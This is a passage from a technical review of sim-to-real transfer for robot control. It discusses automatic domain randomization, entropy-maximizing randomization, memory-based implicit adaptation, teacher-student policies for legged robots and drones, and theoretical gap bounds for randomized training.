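Akkaya and colleagues conclude that wider ranges improve transfer. They hypothesize that a network can't memorize a separate solution for every simulator once the variety is large enough, so a network with memory learns to adapt to whatever physics it meets. In both tables, real performance rises with entropy among the ADR policies, which is consistent with this explanation, but other factors also increase with entropy.

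In the largest runs, the width of the randomization ranges, training time and computing power all increased together. The team also kept changing the setup while the cube policy trained, including the simulator, the network and ADR itself. Changes to the simulator alone can have a large effect. In a simplified task using a cube with only two movable faces, better modelling of the finger joints and new calibration raised the average from 4.8 to 14.3 face rotations on the real hand.

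The two best cube policies are especially weak evidence that wider ranges help. Their entropies differ by 0.012, so the XXL policy's ranges were only about 1% wider, yet it averaged 26.8 moves against the other's 17.8. The difference may be due to longer training or to chance, since results varied widely between trials.

Two pairs of policies, each comparing ADR with hand-set ranges, were trained with equal time and computing power, at a quarter of OpenAI's usual scale. On the block, the ADR policy reached 13.3 targets against 2.7 for hand-set ranges, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On the cube, ADR averaged 3.8 moves against 1.8, and neither policy came close to completing half the scramble.

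Even the matched pairs differ in more than the width of their randomization ranges. By the entropy figures, ADR's ranges for the block were at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones. But ADR's ranges also grew during training, and ADR varied effects missing from the 2018 list of physics ranges, such as tendon stiffness. Any of these differences could have helped.

The medium snapshot of the block policy suggests that wider ranges aren't enough by themselves. Its ranges were about a quarter wider than the hand-set ones, but it reached only 3.2 targets on the real hand, barely more than the 2.7 reached by the policy with hand-set ranges. It had also trained for less than a third as long as that policy. The large snapshot, from the same run as the medium one, had both wider ranges and more training, so we can't tell from these two snapshots which of these raised the result to 13.3.

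### Growing ranges against fixed ones

In a separate experiment, Akkaya and colleagues tested whether it matters that the ranges grow. They took the ranges that ADR had reached in the small, medium, large and XL block policies, and trained a new policy from scratch on each fixed set. They compared these four policies with a new ADR run of the same length.

The ADR policy improved much faster than all four. Policies trained with wider fixed ranges took longer to learn, probably because an untrained policy almost never succeeds in a very hard simulator and so gets too little reward to learn from. With ADR, the policy first learns to turn a block in one simulator and then keeps that skill as conditions become more varied. Training in order of increasing difficulty is called a curriculum.

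ADR's advantage over hand-set ranges may therefore come partly from easier learning at the start, not just from wider ranges. Wide ranges may help only when training reaches them gradually.

To isolate the effect of width, OpenAI could have trained policies on fixed ranges of different widths until they performed equally well in simulation, then run them on the real hand. It did train policies on four widths, but tested them only in simulation.

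### ADR on eight GPUs

Three years later, *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) repeated the block task with much cheaper equipment. It used a four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's hand, and three ordinary cameras to track the block. Training took 2.5 days on eight GPUs, each simulating 16,384 hands at once.

Their version of ADR devotes 40% of the simulated hands to testing the ends of ranges. It widens a range when the average reaches more than 20 targets and narrows it below 5. The ranges start from calibration or best guesses and already have some width. The table shows how far some of them moved, again as multiples of the nominal value except in the last row:

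| Parameter | Starting range | Range after training |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the block | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Friction of the hand | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Motor effort | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Joint stiffness | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.52 |
| Chance of a delayed action at each step | up to 5% | up to 31% |

The range for motor effort grew only upward, presumably because only weaker motors made the task harder, although a preset limit on the range could also explain this. An engineer widening it by hand might well have extended it equally in both directions. Masses and sizes kept their hand-set ranges because the simulator could not change them during a run.

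Handa and colleagues tested the policies on three days, with ten trials each day, because temperature, lighting and wear can change between days. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 targets, while the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. Over all 30 trials, the averages were about 25 and 12. The medians are closer, at 17 and 10, because a few very long trials (one reached 112 targets) raised the ADR average.

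This result is good evidence for ADR because it comes from a different team, hand and simulator, and the ADR policy did better on average on every day. Training time again differed, at 60 hours for ADR and 34 for hand-set ranges. But more time might not have helped the policy with hand-set ranges much, because it had stopped improving after about 32 hours. It also tended to get the block stuck in positions from which the ADR policy could recover.

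The ADR policy tended to close its fingers around the block, which hid the block from the cameras. It also moved slightly less smoothly than the best policy with manually set ranges.

Handa and colleagues also describe a flaw in ADR, which adjusts each range separately and ignores how parameters interact. A policy may cope with a heavy block at ordinary friction and with a slippery block of ordinary weight, yet drop a block that is both heavy and slippery. ADR sets only one parameter to its extreme in each test, so it seldom checks such combinations. The outcome can also depend on which range happens to grow first. To reduce the problem, the team ran ADR separately on each GPU, which produced eight different sets of ranges.

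OpenAI also noticed that policies trained with the same ranges but different random seeds performed quite differently on the real hand. They suspect that many policies are equally good in simulation but differ on hardware. They didn't test this in a controlled experiment, but the observation matters for all the comparisons so far. OpenAI's tables test one policy per setting, so part of any difference between two rows may be due to the random seed. Repeated trials of the same policy can't reveal this.

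### Maximizing entropy under a success constraint

ADR increases entropy only indirectly, by moving one end of one range at a time. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, make entropy the explicit goal. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied randomization distribution p on which the policy π still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\pi,\,p}\; H(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi, p) \ge \alpha$$

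The engineer has to define success (for example, a box ending up within 3 cm of its goal) and choose the required success rate α.

In practice the program alternates between training the policy and updating p. To decide whether it can widen p, it has to predict how often the policy would succeed under a new distribution p′. It does this without running extra tests, by reweighting K episodes from training:

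$$\widehat{\Pr}(\text{success} \mid \pi, p') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p'(\xi_k)}{p(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k$$

Here ξₖ stands for the simulator parameters in episode k, and σₖ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of training boxes are heavy, and the policy succeeds with 90% of light boxes and 50% of heavy ones, so its current success rate is 82%. If p′ makes 40% of boxes heavy, each heavy-box episode gets a weight of 2 and each light-box episode a weight of 0.75, which gives a predicted success rate of 74%. This is above an α of 50%, so the change is allowed.

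Such predictions become unreliable when p′ differs greatly from p, so the program limits how much the distribution can change in one update. If the success rate falls below α, the program searches for a nearby distribution with a higher predicted rate and switches to it.

A high α isn't necessarily better. In one of Tiboni and colleagues' examples, a cart has to balance on a slope of unknown angle. If its motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. If we assume for simplicity that angles are uniformly distributed and the policy has mastered every feasible slope, the range can grow to about 33 degrees in each direction with α at 90%, and to 60 degrees with α at 50%. The lower setting wastes half the episodes on impossible slopes, but the range is less likely to stop growing before the policy has encountered all the possible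 ones. In the cart experiment, policies trained with different values of α all learned to balance on the full feasible range. On a simulated hopping robot, 50% gave good results across the whole parameter space, and the team used it in all its other experiments.

In two of six simulated benchmark tasks, performance declined late in training, probably because the distribution had spread to parameter values that made the tasks too hard. The team dealt with this by keeping the best policy found during training.

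For the real test, a robot arm had to push a box whose centre of mass the policy did not know. The simulator varied 17 parameters, including the box's mass, its friction and the friction in the arm's joints. The table gives success rates, with 30 real trials per method:

| Training method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed ranges at full width | 0.02% | 0% |
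| ADR | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

LSDR is an earlier method that adjusts the distribution towards a reference range that the engineer supplies. On the real robot, DORAEMON succeeded 18 times and LSDR 14, a difference that could be due to chance. ADR succeeded 8 times, so DORAEMON's lead over it is more convincing.

Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's poor result to how slowly it widens its ranges. Each ADR test helps decide whether to move just one end of one parameter's range, and 17 parameters have 34 ends. DORAEMON uses every training episode to adjust all the parameters at once. The comparison therefore shows which method makes better use of a limited number of episodes. OpenAI trained with ADR for months on a far larger scale, and this comparison doesn't show whether DORAEMON would still do better at that scale.

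All ten policies trained on the full randomization ranges from the start failed to learn anything useful, and on the real robot they did worse than policies trained without randomization. This result, shown in the row for fixed ranges, provides some of the real-robot evidence missing from OpenAI's curriculum experiment, although the task is different.

### Varied starting positions instead of a curriculum

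Some recent work on difficult manipulation trains robots without a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. In 2026, Yin and colleagues trained a robot arm this way to insert pegs and screw in table legs, varying where each episode began. An episode could begin with the gripper approaching the object, next to it, or holding it in the air, or with the object almost in its final position, such as a peg partly in the hole.

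Starting near the goal, like ADR's narrow initial ranges, lets an untrained policy succeed often enough to learn from the reward. The policy can then learn to reach those nearby positions from further away. Yin and colleagues found that training became faster and more stable as they ran more simulations in parallel. They think large batches keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned while many starting positions still lead to failure.

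The approach depends on generating useful starting positions. For a rigid peg and a gripper, a program can do this by sampling possible grasps and nudging the peg out of its hole with small random forces. A five-fingered hand halfway through turning a cube face has many more joints and points of contact to arrange, and Yin and colleagues did not try their method on such a hand.

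## An arm pushing a puck, and how a policy with memory adapts to new physics

OpenAI attributed much of its robot hand's success to the network's memory. Peng and colleagues had already run policies with and without memory on the same robot arm on a simpler task, pushing a puck to a target on a table.

### Pushing a puck

The arm belongs to a Fetch robot and has seven joints. It can't grip the puck, so a push that is slightly too hard sends the puck past the target. The simulator varied 95 parameters, many of them masses and damping values for individual parts of the arm:

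| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Gains of the joint controllers | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 73 to 77 cm |
| Average extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 milliseconds |

Peng and colleagues compared four policies, in a simulator with randomized physics and on the real arm:

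| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but recent states and actions as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory and no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomization is clear even with so few trials. Among the policies without memory, the one trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, while the one trained without it failed in all 10. The benefit of memory is less certain. The policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, but the difference from 8 of 12 could be due to chance.

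The team also trained policies with memory while leaving out one kind of variation:

| Left out of training | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Variation in the arm's masses | 64% | 22 |
| Variation in the puck's friction | 48% | 27 |
| Variation in the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Success fell most when training left out delays or noise, which change at every step and which a policy mostly has to tolerate. Much of the benefit of randomization in this task may therefore have come from learning to tolerate variation rather than adapt to it. The policy could in principle have estimated friction, but we can't tell from the success rates whether it did or only used its memory to smooth out noisy position readings.

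### How a network can adapt while its weights stay fixed

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its memory, and updates it at every step. If $h_t$ is the memory at step t, $o_t$ the observation and $a_t$ the action, then

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = g_\theta(h_t)$$

The weights θ stay as training left them. Only the memory changes, so the same observation can lead to different actions after different histories.

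The puck's motion shows how much friction there is. A freely sliding puck slows down at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. If its speed falls from 0.50 to 0.42 metres per second within 0.04 seconds, it is losing 2 metres per second every second, so μ is about 0.2. The right next push depends on μ, because a puck released at speed v slides v²/(2μg). At μ = 0.2 it goes twice as far as at μ = 0.4.

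The puck's free sliding gives no information about its mass, because mass cancels out of the equation. Mass does have an effect while the arm pushes the puck, because a heavier puck makes the joints lag further behind their target angles.

A fixed rule can turn such readings into a running estimate. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0.4, the average friction in training, and moves halfway towards each new reading. If the real puck gives readings of 0.2, the memory goes to 0.30, then 0.25, then 0.225. The estimate improves even though the rule stays the same. If someone reset the memory to 0.4 or swapped the puck for one with different friction, the estimate would be wrong again for a few steps.

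Nobody programs such a rule into the policy, and a real network's memory need not contain a separate number for friction. Training reinforces any use of the memory that raises the average return, and rough information about the puck's friction helps the policy push it with the right force. This adjustment through memory is called implicit adaptation, and OpenAI calls it emergent meta-learning.

### Disturbing the Rubik's cube policy

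Akkaya and colleagues tested their Rubik's cube policy for implicit adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials. In each trial the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times, and the team timed every flip. The first flip took the longest, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster.

A policy that never adapts could produce the same curve if hard trials end early. For example, half the simulators might be easy, with flips that take 4 seconds, and half might be hard, with flips that take 8 seconds and a cube that always falls before the tenth flip. The first flip would then take 6 seconds on average and the tenth would take 4, even though the policy didn't speed up in any simulator. To rule this out, the team averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, so the same simulators contribute to every point on the curve.

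Another possible reason for the speed-up is that each trial starts with the cube in a random position, and after a few flips the fingers probably hold it in a more convenient one. The team therefore disturbed the policy in one of three ways after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth.

In the first test, they wiped the policy's memory. The next flips took longer, though not as long as the first flip of the trial, and later flips sped up again. The wipe didn't change the physics or the cube's position, so the slowdown must have come from the lost memory. The hand still almost never dropped the cube, which fits the idea that a good grip accounts for part of the early improvement.

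Wiping the memory shows that the policy uses it, but not which contents matter. The policy's inputs include positions but no speeds, so the memory may also hold an estimate of how fast the cube is turning. The policy could probably rebuild that estimate within a few 0.08-second steps, far less time than the roughly 4 seconds a flip takes.

In the second test, they left the memory alone and redrew all the physics parameters. Flips slowed and then sped up again, and the hand failed more often than after a wipe. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy kept acting in ways suited to the old physics. Some of the extra failures may have happened simply because the new physics was harder, since a trial that reaches the tenth flip probably has fairly easy physics. The flip times, unlike the failure rates, are limited to completed trials.

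In the third test, the team disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. The team suggests that the memory may have become hard to revise, or that the policy may have had less time to learn about the broken joint. Even with the joint disabled from the start, the policy never performed as well as it did with an intact hand.

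### Reading the memory

A probe is a small separate network that learns to predict something from another network's internal state. Akkaya and colleagues copied the policy's memory at several moments in many simulated trials. They then trained probes to predict from these copies whether a parameter, such as the cube's size, was above or below its average. They tested the probes in simulators with newly drawn parameter values.

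At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80%. Accuracy for its mass stayed between 50% and 60%, although the heaviest cubes weighed more than four times as much as the lightest (158 against 36 grams).

Mass may matter less for this task. The block-turning policy's memory contained more information about mass, and the team suggests this is because that policy tosses the block, while the cube policy turns the cube more deliberately. But low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a larger probe might find it.

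Cube size is also easier to infer, because the policy receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and a larger cube holds the fingertips further apart. The most accurate probe result, the one for size, may therefore reflect geometry more than dynamics.

The team also trained a probe to predict, from the policy's memory, which of eight equal bins the cube's size fell into. A random guess has 3 bits of uncertainty, since 2³ = 8. Within five seconds the uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits and then levelled off near 2 bits, which corresponds to four equally likely bins. By this measure, the memory held enough information to narrow the cube's size to about half the training range. A more exact estimate may not have helped the hand.

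Akkaya and colleagues expected policies trained on wider ranges to store more information. For the block policies, accuracy for size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% with the narrowest ranges to 83% with the widest tested. This matches their expectation, but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. If the team tested each policy on its own range, the question was also easier for the policies with wider ranges, because more of the sizes were far from the average.

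Probes show that the memory stores information, but a network can store information that never affects its actions. Wiping the memory shows that the actions depend on it, without identifying which information matters. Together, these results make implicit adaptation the most likely explanation in simulation.

For the real hand there are only informal observations. It seemed to drop the cube more often early in a trial and after struggling with a stuck face for a while, but the team did not count these cases. They suspect that after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube, the policy's memory no longer held the information it needed for flips.

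### Teachers that receive the true parameters

In the puck and cube experiments, whether the policy learned to infer the physics depended on training. Another approach is to train a policy that receives the true physics from the simulator, then train a second network that works without this information.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this approach for the four-legged robot ANYmal. A "teacher" policy learned by reinforcement learning with access to the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside pushes. One part of the teacher compressed this information into a short list of numbers $\bar{l}$, and another part used the list to choose an action $\bar{a}$. A "student" policy then learned to produce the same list and the same action from the robot's own joint and motion sensors,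 by minimizing

$$L = (\bar{a} - a)^2 + (\bar{l} - l)^2$$

where a and l are the student's versions. The student receives the last 100 sensor readings, or two seconds of history, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024). During this stage the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher supplies the right answer for each situation, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

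This training produced a reflex that nobody programmed. When a front foot catches on a step, the robot lifts it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. The student receives no camera images or other measurements of the terrain, so it has to detect the obstacle from the robot's recent movements. Lee and colleagues found that the moment of the collision strongly influenced the network's later output.

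They also loaded the robot with 10 kg, almost a quarter of its weight, though it had never carried such a load in training. It still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while an older controller based on a hand-built model couldn't climb any. The new controller also drove two robots through four hour-long missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. Its main weakness is that it can only react to ground it has already touched, so the team says it will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

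Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, split the task differently for the A1, a cheaper four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation. In simulation, one network μ compresses 17 physical quantities e into eight numbers z. The quantities are the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. The walking policy π receives z along with the robot's state x and previous action:

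$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. A third network φ then learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

On the real robot, φ replaces μ and updates its estimate ten times a second, while the walking policy chooses 100 actions a second.

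The eight numbers are easier to estimate than the 17 quantities. Different physical causes can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and then no history can tell them apart. The policy doesn't need to distinguish them if they call for the same action. Kumar and colleagues tested this in simulation, with ranges slightly wider than in training:

| Method | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| RMA given the true z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
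| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Randomization only, no information about the physics | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimating the 17 quantities themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA with its estimator switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Tuning z from trial runs in the test setting | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

RMA gained 11.1 percentage points over plain randomization, about four fifths of the 13.8 points gained by receiving the true z. These figures average 1,000 episodes for each of three separately trained policies, so they are much firmer evidence for adaptation than the puck trials, although they come from a simulator. The test also favours methods that adapt quickly, because the simulator redrew the physics about once every 100 steps.

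RMA did worse than plain randomization when its estimator was switched off. A policy that has learned to rely on an estimate of the physics can do worse without it than a policy that never had one.

On the real A1, RMA carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. With the estimator switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward. With the estimator on, it crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two of the estimator's eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip, and they stayed changed after the robot had regained its rhythm. The robot walked down the stairs of a hiking trail successfully in only 70% of trials. Most indoor tests had five trials. The team reports that the robot sometimes failed when it dropped suddenly on stairs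 or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

### Why use a teacher at all?

Training a policy with memory directly can be difficult. Lee and colleagues' student network failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time when they trained it by reinforcement learning alone. Kumar and colleagues got unnatural gaits and poor performance when they gave the history directly to the walking policy.

OpenAI and Peng's team trained their policies directly, but they also used the simulator's hidden information. Both teams gave a second network information that the policy didn't receive, and this network estimated the expected return during training. The real robot runs without the second network, so that network can use any information the simulator has.

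The teacher-student design has a weakness when the robot must take a special action to learn about the physics. For example, the robot that may meet a rough or a slippery floor can take a careful first step to find out which it is on. A teacher that already receives the floor type never takes that step, so the student has no example of it to copy. Before the first step, the student can't tell whether the teacher would walk fast or cautiously. If the student is trained to minimize squared error, it learns the average of the two actions, which may suit neither floor. Direct reinforcement learning can discover the careful step because that step raises the return.

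For Lee and Kumar this seems to have mattered little, since ordinary walking soon gives information about friction and load.

### One policy for many quadrotors

A policy gets information about the physics even faster when flying. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a single policy to fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They first tried direct reinforcement learning with a recurrent policy and saw no sign that it would work. They then generated 1,000 random quadrotors, trained a teacher for each one, and trained one student to imitate the teacher for whichever quadrotor it was flying. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop and training the student took another 1.9 hours.

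Drawing every parameter independently would produce quadrotors that nobody could build, such as a tiny frame with the mass of a large one. The team therefore drew a size first and made mass grow with its cube, from 20 grams to 5 kg. Half of the resulting quadrotors weigh less than about 1 kg, compared with 2.5 kg if mass were drawn uniformly. They then set arm length from mass, with some variation. Maximum thrust was between 1.5 and 5 times the weight.

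The student has only 2,084 weights and a memory of 16 numbers. A linear formula applied to those 16 numbers predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio with a typical error of about 0.2. As with the cube, this shows that the memory contains this information, but doesn't prove that the policy uses it.

The student flew ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kg. On the small Crazyflie, it followed a fast figure-eight with a typical error of 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy trained only for that quadrotor. Eschmann and colleagues report that it adapts within milliseconds, which can only mean a few steps, since it acts every 10 milliseconds. In one test, a pilot accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second and then switched on the policy with an empty memory. The policy brought the quadrotor under control.

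Some failures came from the adaptation itself. Several quadrotors slowly oscillated in height. The policy seems to estimate thrust from changes in velocity, and on these machines the velocity readings came from an external tracking system, probably with a delay. The team reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds, which training had not included. Blending in readings from the onboard accelerometer greatly reduced the oscillation.

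A moving target can also make a policy with memory adapt wrongly. The policy receives only its position and velocity relative to the target, so a sudden jump in the target's velocity looks as if the quadrotor itself had accelerated impossibly fast. A policy trained only to hover could then adapt as if the motors were very strong. To prevent this, the team used moving targets in half of the training episodes. A memoryless policy doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't compare one reading with the next.

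In a second simulator, the policy controlled a quadrotor with a thrust of about 12 times its weight, more than twice the training maximum. The quadrotor remained stable but flew at clearly the wrong height. When the team capped the thrust at 5 times the weight, the quadrotor tracked its path very well.

### Learning across falls

Quadrotors share one body plan, and a few ratios capture most of their differences. Legged robots differ in the number, order and length of their joints, so a short history may not be enough. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds, compared with half a second for RMA.

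The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. In training, it gets a random amount of time in which it can fall and start again, followed by a final attempt, all with the same robot. It learns directly by reinforcement learning to maximize the total reward over all attempts. An early fall can therefore increase the total reward if it provides information that improves later attempts. Training a student to copy an all-knowing teacher provides no such incentive.

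Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. The last column shows TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles:

| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
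| LocoFormer, without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Given the robot's body plan, memory of 64 steps | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network, same training as LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Practice made little difference on most robots, where the policy already did well, but it helped on TRON1, which often fell at first. The recurrent network did badly, although the same type of network flies every quadrotor in RAPTOR. This type of memory may be too limited for so many different bodies, or it may need different training settings. LocoFormer uses a transformer, which can look up individual past moments instead of compressing them all into one list of numbers.

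On real robots, the team damaged or altered the body and watched the policy adjust:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| One knee of a four-legged robot locked | Tipped forward, then walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds |
| Lower legs removed | Stepped in place, then walked on its knees after 7 to 8 seconds |
| Wheels locked while rolling | Switched to walking, and back to rolling once the wheels were free |
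| Two legs, no ankle motors | Fell on the first attempt, walked stably on the third |

Training had not included three-legged robots or missing lower legs. The policy took longest to adapt to the missing lower legs, possibly because it first had to infer that it needed much larger thigh swings. These demonstrations were reported without success rates, so it is unclear how often the policy fails to adapt.

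All of this took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, or about 0.5% as much for each of the 100,000 generated robots. But someone with a single undamaged robot would use far more computing to get a slightly lower score, since the policies trained on the test robots themselves still did best on average. The method also depends on a hand-designed program that generates plausible robots, which Liu and colleagues expect to be hard to write for other skills.

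## What has been proved about randomized training

A policy trained with randomization does well on average over many simulators, but it could still do very badly on the one robot an engineer usually has. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which this cannot happen, and limits on how much performance the policy can lose.

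### A simulator drawn in secret

The model is a set of M simulators that the engineer knows completely. They share the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their dynamics, meaning the probability that an action leads from one state to another. One simulator is drawn at random, each with probability 1/M, and the policy controls it for H steps. The policy does not observe which simulator was drawn, but it can use the full history of what has happened so far. This setup is called a latent Markov decision process.

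| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Number of simulators |
| H | Horizon, the number of steps in an episode (not the entropy of the ranges) |
| S | Number of states |
| D | Diameter: in every simulator, some policy gets from any state to any other in at most D steps on average |
| $J_i(\pi)$ | Expected return of policy π in simulator i |
| $J_i^*$ | Highest expected return that any policy can reach in simulator i |

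Chen and colleagues assume that the real robot behaves exactly like one of the M simulators. They measure a policy by its gap, the return it loses compared with the best policy for the real robot:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J^*_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

This standard is demanding because the best policy for the real robot is suited to the right physics from the first step. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the gap over H steps is at most H. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes if the gap grows more slowly than H, but stays constant if the gap is proportional to H.

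### From the average to a single robot

By the central lemma, if some policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most C in every simulator, then the policy with the highest average return, $\pi_{DR}$, loses at most MC in any one of them.

To prove it, write $\ell_i(\pi) = J_i^* - J_i(\pi)$ for the loss of policy π in simulator i. The best returns $J_i^*$ don't depend on π, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average loss. In particular, its average loss is no higher than that of $\hat\pi$:

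$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(\pi_{DR}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C$$

Multiplying by M shows that the losses of $\pi_{DR}$ add up to at most MC. No policy can beat the best return in a simulator, so none of these losses is negative. The loss in each simulator, including the one that matches the real robot, is therefore at most MC.

The walking robot, for example, may meet a rough floor, where the best possible return is 10, or a slippery one, where it is 5. The gait that tests the floor first gets 9 and 4, so it loses 1 on either floor and C is 1. With two floors, the lemma guarantees that the gait with the best average return loses at most 2 on either. The testing gait has the best average, so the actual loss is 1.

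An example adapted from Chen and colleagues shows that the factor M can't simply be dropped. At each of 1,000 steps, a policy chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a gamble. The gamble gives 1 in one of 4,005 simulators and less than 0.25 in the other 4,004. Trying it once loses more than 0.25 in each of those 4,004, or over 1,001 in total, and gains at most 500 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the gamble. If the real system is the exception, this policy loses 500, half of the available reward. A policy that tried the gamble once and then stayed with the better action would lose less than 0.5 in any simulator.

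### How fast the gap grows

Given the lemma, it remains to find a policy $\hat\pi$ whose loss is small everywhere. This policy never has to run on a robot, since it serves only to bound the loss of $\pi_{DR}$.

The easier case is a set of clearly distinguishable simulators. For any two of them, there must be some state and action for which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ (adding up the absolute differences). Chen and colleagues build $\hat\pi$ as a process of elimination:

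1. Pick two of the remaining simulators and find the state and action where they differ most.
2. Go to that state and try that action n times, where n is large enough to tell the two apart.
3. Discard the simulator that makes the observed results less likely. Repeat until one is left, then follow its best policy.

Getting to the chosen state is awkward when the physics is unknown. The policy tries the fastest route of each simulator in turn, for 2D steps each. The route for the true simulator takes at most D steps on average, so it succeeds within 2D steps at least half the time. Trying all M routes takes up to 2DM steps, which makes at most about 4DM steps per visit on average. With M − 1 comparisons of n visits each, the search takes roughly 4DM²n steps. The lemma adds another factor of M, which gives

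$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The gap grows only with the third power of the logarithm of H. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later reduced this to the logarithm itself.

If two simulators are nearly identical, H steps may not be enough to tell them apart. For an arbitrary finite set, Chen and colleagues use an optimistic policy instead. It acts as if it were in the simulator that promises the highest long-run reward, and discards that simulator once its predictions miss by more than chance would explain. A wrong simulator that survives this check does little harm, because its predictions are still roughly right. The resulting bound is

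$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

so the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H.

They also prove that for some sets of simulators every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH). To see where the square root comes from, suppose two actions differ in average reward by ε. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² steps, which is the whole episode if ε is 1/√H. A policy may therefore choose the worse action for much of the episode and lose about εH = √H. The upper and lower bounds agree in H, apart from a logarithm, but not in M or D. The lower bound holds for every policy trained without real data, however it is trained in simulation.

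These formulas describe how the gap grows, but they are far too loose to predict its size. With ten simulators, a diameter of ten steps and a hidden constant of 1, the √H bound is smaller than H, the largest possible loss, only if the episode is longer than about 1.7 million steps. That is about 37 hours for a policy that acts every 0.08 seconds, like the one for the Rubik's cube.

### Continuous parameters

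Friction can take infinitely many values, so M is infinite and a bound of MC is useless. The chance of drawing exactly the real friction is zero. The argument still works if enough of the simulators are close to the real robot.

Let q be the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real robot. The average loss of $\pi_{DR}$ over all simulators is still at most C, and no loss is negative. The nearby simulators therefore contribute at most C to the average, so the average loss among them is at most C/q. To get from these neighbours to the real robot, suppose that the return changes by at most L per unit of distance, both for $\pi_{DR}$ and for the real robot's best policy. Then

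$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) \le \frac{C}{q} + 2L\varepsilon$$

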